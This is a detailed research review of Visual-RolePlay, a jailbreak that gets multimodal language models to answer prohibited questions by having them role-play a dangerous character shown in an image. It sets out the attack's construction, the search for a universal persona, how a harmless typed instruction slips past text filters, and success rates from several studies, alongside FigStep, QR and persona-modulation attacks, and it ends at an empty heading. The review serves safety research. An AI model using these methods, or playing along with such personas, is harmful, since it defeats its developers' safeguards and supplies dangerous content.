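# Visual-RolePlay: jailbreaking multimodal language models with images of high-risk characters

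## What the attack is and how it is built

Visual-RolePlay (VRP) is a method for jailbreaking multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which means making them answer questions that their developers trained them to refuse. MLLMs accept images as well as text and answer in text. The attacker shows the model a picture of a dangerous character, with the harmful question written underneath, and asks the model to answer as that character. Jailbreaks that assign a role in plain text already existed, but VRP was new in putting the role into the image. *Visual-RolePlay* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, May 2024) presented the method and tested it on five models, four of them open and one, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, closed.

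### How an image reaches the language model

An MLLM typically has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical vectors. A connector converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the tokens of the typed prompt, and writes its answer. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes some connectors that only rescale the visual vectors to the right size and others that use learned queries to extract the visual information relevant to the text.

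An MLLM's ability to refuse comes mostly from its language model, which developers train further on unsafe requests after the main training. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) points out that unsafe image-text pairs are much harder to collect than unsafe text, so MLLMs tend to get little dedicated safety training on images. In the MLLMs of 2023 and 2024, the language model was usually an off-the-shelf model that had finished its safety training before it was connected to an image encoder.

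### Why refusals may not carry over to pictures

Training the connector teaches the system to interpret pictures, but does not by itself teach it to refuse harmful requests in them. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) wrote in *FigStep* that developers had aligned visual input with text in meaning but not in safety. They tested this with 50 harmful questions on three open models, first typing the whole attack as text and then moving the harmful part of the same wording into an image. LLaVA-1.5 gave prohibited answers to 60% of the questions when the attack was all text and 92% when the harmful part was in an image. For MiniGPT-4, the figures were 30% and 90%. CogVLM went from 0% to 82%, but its zero is poor evidence of refusal because it handled typed questions badly in general and tended to reply that the image held no information.

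Liu and colleagues had a different explanation. They paired harmful typed questions with either a relevant photograph or an irrelevant one, and LLaVA-1.5 answered far more often when the photograph was relevant. Their hypothesis was that a relevant picture brings the vision-language component into play, which developers had trained without safety data, while an irrelevant picture leaves the language model, and its refusals, in charge. Their own larger test fits this only in part. Averaged over 13 topics, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model gave unsafe answers to 41% of plain typed questions, to 45% when a generated picture stood in for the key phrase, and to 72% when the image simply showed the key phrase in writing. The writing did most of the work. (A generated picture may also have left the model unsure what the user wanted, which would hold its figure down.)

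Newer models respond differently to writing in images. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them, with up to 32 billion parameters, using a neutral typed request that referred to the image's contents. Refusal rates ranged across models from 10% to 93% when the image was a harmful picture, and from 62% to 100% when it showed the harmful request in writing. Li and colleagues conclude that reading the words in an image triggers the refusals a model learned from text. In each model, they found between 48 and 130 individual neurons that drive refusal of harmful text, and at most nine that drive refusal of harmful pictures.

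The claim that refusals do not carry over from typed requests to images is now largely out of date for writing inside an image, but it still partly holds for pictures. D'Incà and colleagues amplified the internal signal that marks refusal of typed requests as three recent models processed images. At most layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so some of what they had learned from text did transfer. They also refused many safe images, because the presence of an image produced internal activity that resembled the refusal signal.

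This last effect matters for interpreting any experiment in the field. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) covers eleven models, and attaching an image shifted the refusal threshold in some of them, whatever the request, but not in others. None of the labels the study tried predicted which models would show the effect. Ma and colleagues attached a blank image to their text-only comparisons, which at least keeps the presence of an image constant.

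### Three families of attack

Ma and colleagues sort earlier attacks on MLLMs into three families. Perturbation-based attacks use an optimisation procedure to alter an image's pixels in ways that push the model towards compliance. To a person, the changes look like noise or are invisible. The procedure usually needs access to the model's internals, and the changes it finds tend to work only on that model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes poor transfer to models whose internals the attacker cannot see as the persistent weakness of these methods, and tries to fix it.

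In a text-based attack, the attacker types a jailbreak prompt written for ordinary language models into an MLLM, but a filter on typed input can catch it.

Structure-based attacks carry the harmful meaning in image content that anyone can see and read. VRP is a structure-based attack, as are the two attacks that Ma and colleagues compare it with. These attacks are less distinct from text-based attacks than the names suggest, because much of their image content is typography, or text rendered as part of a picture.

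FigStep, from Gong and colleagues, turns a harmful question into the heading of a list and renders it as an image, with empty numbered items below. The typed prompt is neutral and asks the model to fill in the items. Gong and colleagues reasoned that a model is less likely to refuse when completing a list than when faced with a direct question. Their tests support this, since showing the original question in the image and asking for an answer produced prohibited answers at a rate of only 0% on LLaVA-1.5, 26% on MiniGPT-4 and 4% on CogVLM, far below FigStep's rates on the same models.

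Query relevant (QR), from Liu and colleagues, splits the question between an image and the typed text. A language model picks out the key phrase that makes the question harmful. An image generator draws the phrase, and the written phrase goes below the drawing. The typed question stays mostly the same but refers to the image in place of the key phrase.

Ma and colleagues saw two gaps in this work. First, FigStep and QR change only the format of a request, while text jailbreaks often also supply a context, a reason or pretence under which the usual rules seem not to apply. Second, each new question required new work, which becomes impractical for a large set of questions.

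The first gap is real, and VRP addresses it with the persona. The second is less clear-cut. FigStep's typed prompt never changes, and a new question only needs to be reworded and rendered as an image. The basic form of VRP takes more work, since every question needs a new persona and a new portrait. Only the universal form, described below, addresses the second gap.

### The design

The basic form starts from a single harmful question and runs in five steps.

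1. A language model receives the question and proposes a persona who would be likely to answer it. It writes a short description of the persona's most telling traits, then expands this into a fuller description for an image generator. Ma and colleagues had the model work in this order because they expected better portraits from it.
2. The image generator draws the persona. Separately, ordinary software renders the short description as text.
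3. The same software renders the question, word for word. Ma and colleagues avoided rewording because they thought it weakened earlier attacks: QR's key phrase, for example, conveys only part of what the attacker wanted to know.
4. The pieces go into one composite image, with the description at the top, the portrait in the middle and the question at the bottom.
5. The attacker sends the composite with a short typed instruction, which tells the model to take the part of the person shown and deal with the request in the image.

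The typed instruction is the same every time and contains nothing harmful. Ma and colleagues write a plain question as a pair (T, ⊥), meaning text with no image. The attack converts this into a pair (T\*, I\*), where T\* is the fixed instruction and I\* is an image that carries both the persona and the question. A check that looks only at T\* therefore has no harmful content to detect. In Ma and colleagues' test, Llama Guard, a guard model (a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe), classified the instruction as safe.

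The third step is surprising given FigStep's results. VRP writes the plain question into an image and asks for an answer, which is roughly the setup that did so badly for Gong and colleagues. If VRP does better, the difference has to come from what surrounds the question, namely the description, the portrait and the instruction to play a part. Experiments are needed to show which of these matters most.

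The attack also depends on a fairly capable target model. The model has to read two pieces of text in one image, connect them with the figure between them, and stay in a role while it answers. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a model that is poor at following instructions or understanding images may fail at the role-play altogether. Another limitation they name is the image generator, because a bad portrait may make the attack less effective.

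### What the attacker needs

The threat model (what the attacker can and cannot do) assumes only black-box access, which means the attacker can send inputs and read the text that comes back but cannot see the model's parameters or internal states, or retrain it. Each attempt is a single turn with no earlier conversation, apart from any system prompt (standing instructions) already in place. Gong and colleagues assume nearly the same for FigStep and note that this describes a regular user of someone else's service. A VRP attacker also needs a language model that will write the personas and an image generator that will draw them. Ma and colleagues used openly available models for both.

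### The universal character

The universal version uses one persona for every question. The description and portrait stay fixed, and only the strip of text at the bottom changes. Ma and colleagues use a language model to search for a persona that works this broadly.

Visual-RolePlay first splits a collection of harmful questions at random into training, validation and test sets. In the first round, the language model receives a sample of training questions and generates several personas that might suit all of them. Each persona is then tested in the full attack on a batch of training questions and scored by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful questions that get an answer judged both harmful and relevant. In later rounds, the language model receives some of the best personas so far, with their scores, and generates new ones intended to score higher. These examples are drawn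 at random from the top scorers so that the new personas do not all resemble the same one. The search needs only the target's replies and a way to judge them, not gradients or access to the target's internals.

When many personas are tested on a limited batch of training questions, the top scorer may lead by luck or because its traits happen to suit those particular questions, a problem known as overfitting. To guard against this, Ma and colleagues take the leading personas from each round and score them again on the validation questions, which were not used to write them. They choose the persona c with the highest success rate S(c, V) on the validation set V, regardless of its training score. They then measure its performance on the test questions, which were not used to write or choose the personas.

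All three sets come from one collection, so the test of the "universal" persona shows only that it carries over to new questions of a similar kind, not that it works on any harmful question. The search also requires many attacks on the target model, because every candidate needs a full batch. The single-turn rule limits the length of each conversation but not the number of conversations. In the first version of the paper, Ma and colleagues acknowledged that training a universal image takes more resources than making one for a specific question. The extra effort is worthwhile only when the attacker has many questions to ask or can reuse the persona on models other than the one used in the search.

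### Versions and authors

The paper has two versions with the same title. The first, dated 25 May 2024, lists seven authors. The second, dated 12 June 2024, lists only four of them, Siyuan Ma, Weidi Luo, Yu Wang and Xiaogeng Liu, and leaves out Muhao Chen, Bo Li and Chaowei Xiao. It also changes a few of the reported success rates and rewrites the limitations, removing the remark about the resources the universal search needs and adding the one about weak target models. Citations use either author list, so they can appear to refer to two different papers.

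Both versions are preprints, and no conference or journal version appears to have followed. In March 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp still listed only the preprint on its page for Xiaogeng Liu, one of the authors, though it listed conference versions of some of Liu's other preprints from 2024.

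## How often it worked: the authors' tests and later independent ones

Ma and colleagues tested VRP on two collections of harmful questions. The first, RedTeam-2K, has 2,000 questions in 16 categories and comes from an earlier project by some of the same researchers. Ma's team used 1,600 of these questions to search for the universal character and kept the other 400 for testing. The second is the test set of HarmBench, a public framework for automated attacks on language models. The team tested the four open models on both collections and Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision on HarmBench only.

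### What counts as a success

Two language models judge every reply. Llama Guard decides whether the reply is harmful. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, receives the question along with the reply and decides whether the reply attempts to do what the question asked, however harmful or harmless it is. The attack succeeds only if both say yes:

ASR = (1/|Q|) × Σ [ harmful(Rᵢ) ∧ relevant(Qᵢ, Rᵢ) ]

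Here Q is the set of questions, |Q| is the number of questions, Rᵢ is the model's reply to the attack built from question Qᵢ, and ∧ means "and". Each term in the sum is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Ma and colleagues added the relevance judge after they noticed that Llama Guard also flagged replies of no use to an attacker. Some of these replies only repeated the harmful question, while others described the villain in the picture in sinister language without answering the question. Role-play makes the second kind of reply more likely, so a harm judge alone would probably have inflated VRP's success rate more than those of competing attacks.

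Neither judge checks whether an answer is correct. Ma and colleagues define the attacker's goal as getting correct answers to prohibited questions, but a vague or mistaken answer can still count towards ASR if it is harmful in tone and on topic. They do not report how often their judges agree with human raters.

VRP succeeded against LLaVA-1.6 on 152 of the 400 questions in the RedTeam-2K test set, a score of 38.00%. Each question accounts for 0.25 points.

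### Results on the five models

The table gives attack success rates (ASR), in percent, from the second version of the paper. "Typed" means the plain question was entered as text with a blank image, and "written" means it was rendered as an image, with a short request to fulfil it.

| Model | Question set | Typed | Written | FigStep | QR | VRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | RedTeam-2K | 7.75 | 6.50 | 15.00 | 20.50 | 38.00 |
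| Qwen-VL-Chat | RedTeam-2K | 5.00 | 9.25 | 20.50 | 16.75 | 29.50 |
| OmniLMM (12B) | RedTeam-2K | 19.00 | 13.00 | 22.25 | 16.00 | 28.50 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | RedTeam-2K | 8.25 | 8.25 | 22.00 | 13.00 | 28.25 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | HarmBench | 11.67 | 5.36 | 27.44 | 23.97 | 41.64 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | HarmBench | 1.89 | 8.20 | 27.76 | 25.55 | 30.28 |
| OmniLMM (12B) | HarmBench | 30.60 | 13.25 | 23.66 | 17.35 | 31.55 |
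| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | HarmBench | 11.36 | 22.08 | 30.91 | 8.52 | 34.38 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | HarmBench | 6.62 | 14.51 | 31.23 | 26.50 | 37.85 |

VRP beat FigStep and QR in all nine rows, with scores from 28.25% to 41.64%. It also did far better than the plain question written in an image, so the rest of the VRP input has a large effect.

The exception is OmniLMM, which gave harmful, relevant answers to 30.60% of the HarmBench questions when they were simply typed. VRP raised that to 31.55%, or three more answers, and both older attacks did worse than plain typing. A high ASR is weak evidence that an attack works when the model hardly refuses anything.

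According to the paper's abstract, VRP outperforms "the strongest baselines", QR and FigStep, by an average of 14.3 points. In the body of the paper, 14.3 is the margin over QR alone, and the margin over FigStep is 9.8. FigStep did better than QR in eight of the table's nine rows, so the abstract's figure is the margin over the weaker baseline. Averaging the rows gives margins of 14.6 points over QR, 8.8 over FigStep, and 8.2 over whichever did better in each row. The table in the paper's first version, which differs in one of these cells, gives 14.2 over QR and 8.4 over FigStep. The reported 14.3 is therefore about right for QR, but neither table yields 9.8 for FigStep.

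Some of FigStep's shortfall may also come from how it rewords questions. In the example Ma and colleagues print, the rewording turned a remark about hurting an animal into a request for steps to avoid doing so, which any model can safely answer. This supports their decision to copy questions word for word, but it also means the comparison partly tests how well someone carried out FigStep's rewording.

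### Sampling error and inconsistent figures

With 400 questions, a score of 38% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way, and a difference between two attacks has a margin of 6 or 7 points if their results are treated as independent. VRP's 17.5-point lead over QR on LLaVA is well outside that range. Its lead over FigStep on Qwen-VL-Chat with HarmBench is 2.5 points, or eight questions, and could easily be chance. Both attacks used the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but the paper does not include one. The consistent direction of the differences across nine rows is better evidence than most of the individual gaps.

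The paper also gives inconsistent scores for VRP on RedTeam-2K. InternVL's score is 24.50% in the first version's main table and 28.25% in the second's. The second version still uses 24.50% as the undefended score in its table on defences, and both versions give 28.25% in the table of tests on the parts of the image. OmniLMM's score is 28.50% in the main table and 31.25% in the table on image parts. Ma and colleagues do not explain either discrepancy. The differences may come from separate runs, since the personas, portraits and replies can all vary between runs, or they may be copying errors.

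The discrepancies are 15 questions for InternVL and 11 for OmniLMM. The InternVL discrepancy matters particularly because the lower figure would cut VRP's lead over FigStep from 6.25 points to 2.5.

Ma and colleagues state that the HarmBench test set contains 320 questions, but their percentages match a total of 317. For example, the 41.64% for LLaVA is 132 out of 317, and no whole number out of 320 gives that figure. The three missing questions could not change any conclusion.

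### One persona for every question

Ma and colleagues searched for a universal character twice, once against LLaVA and once against Qwen-VL-Chat, and then tested each winning persona on all four open models. In each search, they generated 30 candidate personas and tried each one on 256 training questions, making about 7,700 attacks on the target model before validation.

| Persona found on | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen-VL-Chat | OmniLMM | InternVL 1.5 | Average |
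|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 45.00 | 33.00 | 24.50 | 28.25 | 32.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 38.00 | 31.75 | 20.00 | 28.00 | 29.4 |

The universal persona found on LLaVA had a 45.00% success rate on that model, compared with 38.00% when Ma and colleagues wrote a new persona for each question. The universal persona had already beaten 29 others, whereas nobody tested the tailored ones before using them. This probably explains why it did better, even though a tailored persona should fit its question more closely.

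Ma and colleagues present the averages as evidence of transfer, but each average includes the model on which the persona was found. Without that model, the average is 28.6% for the persona found on LLaVA and 28.7% for the one found on Qwen-VL-Chat. The two personas therefore transferred about equally well, and the gap between 32.7% and 29.4% comes entirely from their results on the models where they were found. The personas did transfer, since on InternVL they worked about as well as personas written for each question. On OmniLMM, however, both did worse than the tailored personas, and the one from Qwen-VL-Chat also did worse than FigStep. The test covered four open models and one question set. Ma and colleagues did not try a universal persona on Gemini, so how well one transfers to a closed commercial model is unknown.

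### Combining VRP with the older attacks

Ma and colleagues also replaced the plain question at the bottom of the VRP image with the image content of FigStep or QR, and added that attack's typed request to their own. Both older attacks succeeded more often on all four open models when combined with VRP. FigStep's success rate rose from 15.00% to 24.50% on LLaVA, but by only 2 to 3 points on the other three models, which is within sampling error. QR's rose by 5 to 13.5 points, with the largest gain on Qwen-VL-Chat, from 16.75% to 30.25%.

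Ma and colleagues read this as a sign that role-play strengthens other attacks. But the combinations mostly did worse than VRP alone, a comparison that would matter more to an attacker. On LLaVA, they reached 24.50% and 25.50%, against 38.00% for VRP. Only QR with VRP on Qwen-VL-Chat beat VRP alone, by three questions. One likely cause is the rewording, which VRP alone avoids. The combined inputs also give the model two sets of typed instructions to follow at once, which could lower the score for reasons unrelated to safety.

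### TrustGen: refusal rates on ten newer models

In February 2025, Huang, Gao and colleagues included VRP in TrustGen, a benchmark in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*. They ran five attacks on ten models, most of them much stronger than those in the original tests. This check is largely independent, although two of the more than 60 authors, Bo Li and Chaowei Xiao, are also listed on the first version of the VRP paper.

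A language model wrote new questions for the benchmark from examples that a web-browsing agent had collected on 45 unsafe topics. For VRP, GPT-4o-mini then wrote the personas using a lightly edited version of the original prompt. Huang and colleagues do not seem to state the number of questions, but all their scores are multiples of half a point, which fits 200 questions per attack. They report the share of attacks that each model refused, so lower scores are worse.

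| Model | Refused VRP (%) | Refused FigStep (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 87.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.5 | 57.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 77.5 | 38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.5 | 70 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 7 | 22.5 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 2.5 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.5 | 29.5 |

On average, the ten models refused VRP 59.85% of the time, less often than any of the other four attacks. They refused FigStep 63.05% of the time, QR 83.10%, and the two attacks that optimise pixels more than 90%. But no model's refusal rate was close to VRP's average. Five refused VRP at least 89% of the time, four refused it less than 30% of the time, and only Llama 3.2 90B was in between. The averages for VRP and FigStep are similar, but individual models showed large differences in both directions, and four of the ten refused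 FigStep less often than VRP.

Huang and colleagues found that larger models generally refused more often than smaller ones from the same family. Against VRP, the larger Gemini and Llama models refused far more often, but GPT-4o refused less often than GPT-4o-mini.

### Why non-refusal is not success

Subtracting these refusal rates from 100 does not give an ASR, because a model can fail to refuse without answering the question. It may misread the picture, talk about something else, or play the character without getting to the request. The subtraction would give VRP a 97.5% success rate on Llama 3.2 11B, more than twice its best score in the original paper.

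*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) sorts replies into refusal, misunderstanding, partial answers and compliance. In one of its attacks, a visual riddle, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 25.8% of the time, misunderstood 67.8% of the time and complied only 5.4% of the time. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have put the attack's success rate at 74.2%. The gap between non-refusal and compliance may well be smaller for VRP, because riddles are presumably easier to misunderstand than a question written out in full.

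In TrustGen, Huang and colleagues judged replies with Llama Guard 3, a later version of the model that Ma and colleagues used to judge harm. It classifies replies as safe or unsafe, which is not quite the same as detecting refusals, and Huang and colleagues describe no separate check for relevance. A harmless misunderstanding could therefore be counted as a refusal. A reply that describes the villain at length but never answers the question could be counted as a successful attack, the error that led Ma and colleagues to add their second judge. The refusal rates are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted VRP and Llama 3.2 11B mostly did not, but they don't reliably show how many usable answers an attacker would have got.

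### VRP as a baseline in 2025

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure in *JPRO*, which compares their own attack with older ones. They ran the official VRP code with GPT-4.1 as the helper model. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm and fit with the question, and only a 5 counted as a success. Their RedTeam-2K scores are consistent with a run on all 2,000 questions, which would make the sampling error about 2 points. For HarmBench, they used 200 questions.

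| Model | VRP on RedTeam-2K (%) | VRP on HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.95 | 34.50 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.40 | 37.00 |
| GPT-4o | 23.20 | 10.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.70 | 19.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.75 | 12.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.80 | 22.50 |

The two small open models resisted the attack no better than their 2024 counterparts. The closed models mostly resisted it better, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was a clear exception on RedTeam-2K.

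These results undercut the claim that VRP is stronger than FigStep. On both question sets, VRP beat FigStep on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but lost to it on the other four models. Averaged over the six models, the two attacks were less than half a point apart on each set. VRP still beat QR on average, by about 7 points on RedTeam-2K and 3.5 on HarmBench. The advantage over FigStep that Ma and colleagues measured seems to have depended on the models they chose or on how they ran FigStep.

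In TrustGen, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini refused every VRP attack, but Zhou and colleagues counted nearly one attack in five on the same model as a complete success. The two groups used different questions, helper models and judges, and either the questions or the stronger helper could account for much of the gap. VRP scores therefore depend on the whole test setup as well as the target model.

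### Models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a VRP score for a model released in 2026, and at least one large recent test left the attack out. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) ran five other attacks against models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They chose attacks that succeeded often for the computing time they needed. They tried FigStep and QR in a preliminary trial on 50 samples but did not select them. VRP was not in that trial.

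The nearest evidence is FigStep's results on two models from 2025. In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026), FigStep succeeded 0.6% of the time on GPT-5, no more often than direct requests, but 24.4% of the time on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, where direct requests succeeded 8.4% of the time. The paper infers from the low score that GPT-5 may have filters that read text inside images. Such filters could also block VRP, which writes the whole question into the picture. But FigStep's scores can't be substituted for VRP's. In TrustGen, Claude 3 Haiku refused FigStep less often than VRP (57.5% versus 95.5%), while Gemini 1.5 Flash refused FigStep more often (70% versus 29.5%).

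## What the image adds to text role-play

VRP's success rates reflect both the role-play and the picture. To separate their effects, Ma and colleagues compared VRP with textual role-play (TRP), which gives the model the same persona in text alongside a blank image. They also tested VRP with parts of the picture removed or replaced.

### Role-play jailbreaks before VRP

The best-known early examples are the "Do Anything Now" prompts that ChatGPT users shared online, which told the model to act as an AI without rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues studied such prompts in *"Do Anything Now"* (2023), which Ma and colleagues cite as a precedent.

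Writing these prompts by hand is slow, so *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) automates most of the work with a language model. The attacker starts with a request that the target would normally refuse. An assistant model proposes personas likely to comply, then writes prompts that steer the target into each persona. With GPT-4 as the assistant, Shah and colleagues collected 45 replies per target on each of 43 harmful topics.

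| Model | Harmful replies without a persona (%) | Harmful replies with a persona (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 42.48 |
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 61.03 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23 | 35.92 |

The true rates were probably higher. GPT-4 also judged the replies, and when Shah and colleagues labelled 300 of them by hand, they found it had missed about a third of the harmful ones.

GUARD, which Jin, Chen and colleagues published in 2024, uses role-play on the attacking side as well. Several language models take on roles and work together to write jailbreak prompts in ordinary language.

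In VRP's first step, a language model picks a persona likely to answer the question, which closely resembles persona modulation. VRP's main change is to move the persona and the question from the typed text into the image.

### The text-filter test

Ma and colleagues used Llama Guard to filter the typed inputs of JailBreakV-28K, a collection of jailbreaks from the same project as RedTeam-2K. The filter cut the text attacks' success rate from 28% to 3% on Qwen-VL-Chat and from 61–66% to 6–7% on the other three open models.

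VRP uses the same typed instruction in every attack, so Llama Guard's judgment that the instruction is safe counts as only one classification. Llama Guard did not receive the image, so the test shows only that a filter on typed text cannot stop an attack whose harmful content is elsewhere. FigStep's neutral typed prompt would presumably pass too. A service that reads the text in images, or uses a guard model that accepts images, might still catch VRP.

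Ma and colleagues do not report screening the TRP prompts, which would have been the closest comparison. They also do not report how many harmless prompts Llama Guard blocked, so the filter's effect on ordinary users is unknown.

Without filters, the text attacks succeeded far more often than VRP on three of the four open models, where VRP scored between 28% and 38% on RedTeam-2K. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different sets of prompts and Ma and colleagues do not specify whether they applied their relevance judge to the text attacks. Still, it suggests that VRP's advantage over text jailbreaks came more from avoiding text filters than from getting the model to comply.

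### The same persona in text

The comparison with TRP is more direct because both attacks use the same personas. The table gives success rates in percent from the second version of the paper and VRP's lead in percentage points from both versions.

| Model | Question set | TRP | VRP | Lead, second version | Lead, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | RedTeam-2K | 24.75 | 38.00 | 13.25 | 13.25 |
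| Qwen-VL-Chat | RedTeam-2K | 2.50 | 29.50 | 27.00 | 27.00 |
| OmniLMM | RedTeam-2K | 28.25 | 28.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| InternVL 1.5 | RedTeam-2K | 27.50 | 28.25 | 0.75 | −3.00 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | HarmBench | 39.43 | 41.64 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | HarmBench | 10.07 | 30.28 | 20.21 | −3.79 |
| OmniLMM | HarmBench | 27.44 | 31.55 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| InternVL 1.5 | HarmBench | 37.54 | 34.38 | −3.16 | −3.16 |
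| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | HarmBench | 27.13 | 37.85 | 10.72 | 10.72 |

In the second version, VRP clearly leads TRP in four of the nine rows: both Qwen-VL-Chat rows, LLaVA on RedTeam-2K, and Gemini. The other five differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. For example, VRP leads by one question out of 400 on OmniLMM with RedTeam-2K, and TRP leads by ten questions on InternVL with HarmBench.

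The image version leads text role-play (TRP) by 8.4 points on average, but by only 4.0 without Qwen-VL-Chat. Much of the large gap on that model comes from TRP's failure. With RedTeam-2K, TRP scored 2.50% on Qwen-VL-Chat, while the plain typed question scored 5.00%. In the one TRP reply that Ma and colleagues print, the model declines the role and answers as an AI.

TRP was also the strongest of the older methods in the study, averaging 25.0% over the nine rows, compared with 24.5% for FigStep and 18.7% for QR. It is nevertheless not among "the strongest baselines" named in the abstract.

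### What changed between the versions

In the first version, TRP won three of the nine comparisons, yet Ma and colleagues wrote that the data "consistently" showed VRP ahead. In the second version, TRP won one, and they changed the wording to "in most cases". Two scores had changed without explanation: VRP's on InternVL with RedTeam-2K, discussed earlier, and TRP's on Qwen-VL-Chat with HarmBench, which fell from 34.07% to 10.07%.

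The drop in TRP's score is harder to explain. The old figure is exactly 108 out of 317 questions, but the new one, 10.07%, doesn't match any whole number of questions, though every other HarmBench score in the table does. The new figure may be a typing error, or it may come from a run with fewer valid replies. But the old figure also looks odd, because it is far above the same model's 2.50% on RedTeam-2K. With the first version's numbers, VRP's average lead over TRP is 5.3 points instead of 8.4.

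### What the comparison mixes together

Even with reliable numbers, the comparison would not isolate the effect of showing the persona in a picture, because TRP seems to move the question into the typed prompt along with the persona. Ma and colleagues define TRP as using a blank image, so the question can only be in the typed prompt. Their printed example does not confirm this, since its typed text contains the persona and the instructions but no question. The omission is probably confined to the example, because most of the models gave relevant answers to at least a quarter of the questions under TRP, which they could hardly have done without receiving them.

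VRP makes three changes to TRP at once. It moves the question and the written description of the persona into the image, and it adds a portrait. Moving the question can have a large effect on its own. When Ma and colleagues used no persona, writing the question in an image instead of typing it lowered the success rate on OmniLMM with HarmBench by 17 points and raised it on InternVL by 11. Most of the differences between VRP and TRP are smaller than that.

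### Removing and replacing parts of the image

The tests on image parts give better evidence about the portrait. The question stays in the image in every condition. Ma and colleagues removed either the portrait or the written description, or replaced one of them with a version made from a phrase describing a harmless person. The table gives success rates on RedTeam-2K, in percent.

| Model | Full image | No portrait | No description | Harmless portrait | Harmless description |
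|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 38.00 | 27.50 | 32.75 | 18.25 | 30.00 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 29.50 | 19.25 | 26.75 | 18.25 | 21.75 |
| OmniLMM | 31.25 | 28.00 | 19.00 | 20.25 | 30.00 |
| InternVL 1.5 | 28.25 | 19.00 | 24.75 | 9.75 | 12.25 |
| Average | 31.8 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 16.6 | 23.5 |

Adding the portrait raised the success rate by 8.3 points on average. The gain was 9 to 11 points on three models and about 3 on OmniLMM, where the written description mattered much more.

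The condition without a portrait gives the model the persona and question as writing in an image, whereas TRP apparently gives both as typed text. Putting the words in an image raised the success rate on Qwen-VL-Chat from 2.50% to 19.25%, made little difference on LLaVA and OmniLMM, and lowered it on InternVL from 27.50% to 19.00%. Adding the portrait then raised the rate on InternVL by 9.25 percentage points. VRP and TRP may therefore have nearly tied on that model because the portrait made up for its lower susceptibility to words in an image. These comparisons draw on two tables that may reflect separate runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

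The size of the portrait's effect is uncertain for two reasons. The typed instruction refers to a person in the image, so removing the portrait also removes part of what the instruction refers to. Ma and colleagues also did not test the instruction with an image that contained only the question, so we cannot separate the persona's contribution to VRP's success from the instruction's.

### Why a mismatched portrait does worse than none

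Adding a harmless portrait lowered the success rate by an average of 6.8 points compared with using no portrait. The drop was 8 to 9 points on three models but only 1 point on Qwen-VL-Chat. So not just any picture of a person raises the success rate. This fits an earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that LLaVA-1.5 answered harmful questions more often when they came with a relevant photograph than with an irrelevant one.

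The most likely explanation is that the model receives conflicting information about whom to play, and if it follows the friendly face, it may answer as a harmless person would. The contradiction might instead confuse the model, so that it describes the picture or fails to address the request. The success rate cannot distinguish these explanations because refusals and muddled answers both count as failures.

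The reverse mismatch, a dangerous portrait with a harmless description, gave less consistent results. On InternVL, it scored half as high as the dangerous portrait alone. On OmniLMM, it scored 30.00%, compared with 19.00% for the portrait alone and 31.25% for the full image. For OmniLMM, having some description where the model was instructed to look for one seems to have mattered more than the description's content.

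### How well models follow a pictured persona

If a portrait works by making the role more convincing, models should follow pictured personas well in harmless settings too. In *A Thousand Words or An Image*, Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar (2025) tested this with 40 ordinary personas, such as a chef from Paris. They gave each persona to five models in several forms and asked 60 questions about the character's age, job and home. Two language models scored the answers on a 5-point scale.

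A portrait with a short description printed below it, which is close to VRP's layout, produced the answers most consistent with the persona on three of the five models. On GPT-4o, it scored 3.91, compared with 3.44 for a text persona and 3.03 for a portrait alone. Text did better on both Llama models. Text personas also produced more distinctive language on every model, and when GPT-4o chose the best answer overall, it picked the text persona's at least 94% of the time. The comparison favoured text because the text persona was a detailed description, while the printed description was only one line.

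Broomfield and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to pay attention to text in images. Their study included no harmful requests, so it cannot show that following a role more closely makes a model less likely to refuse. But it does show that the best format for conveying a role varies by model, as the VRP results also suggest.

### Human red-teamers and paired prompts

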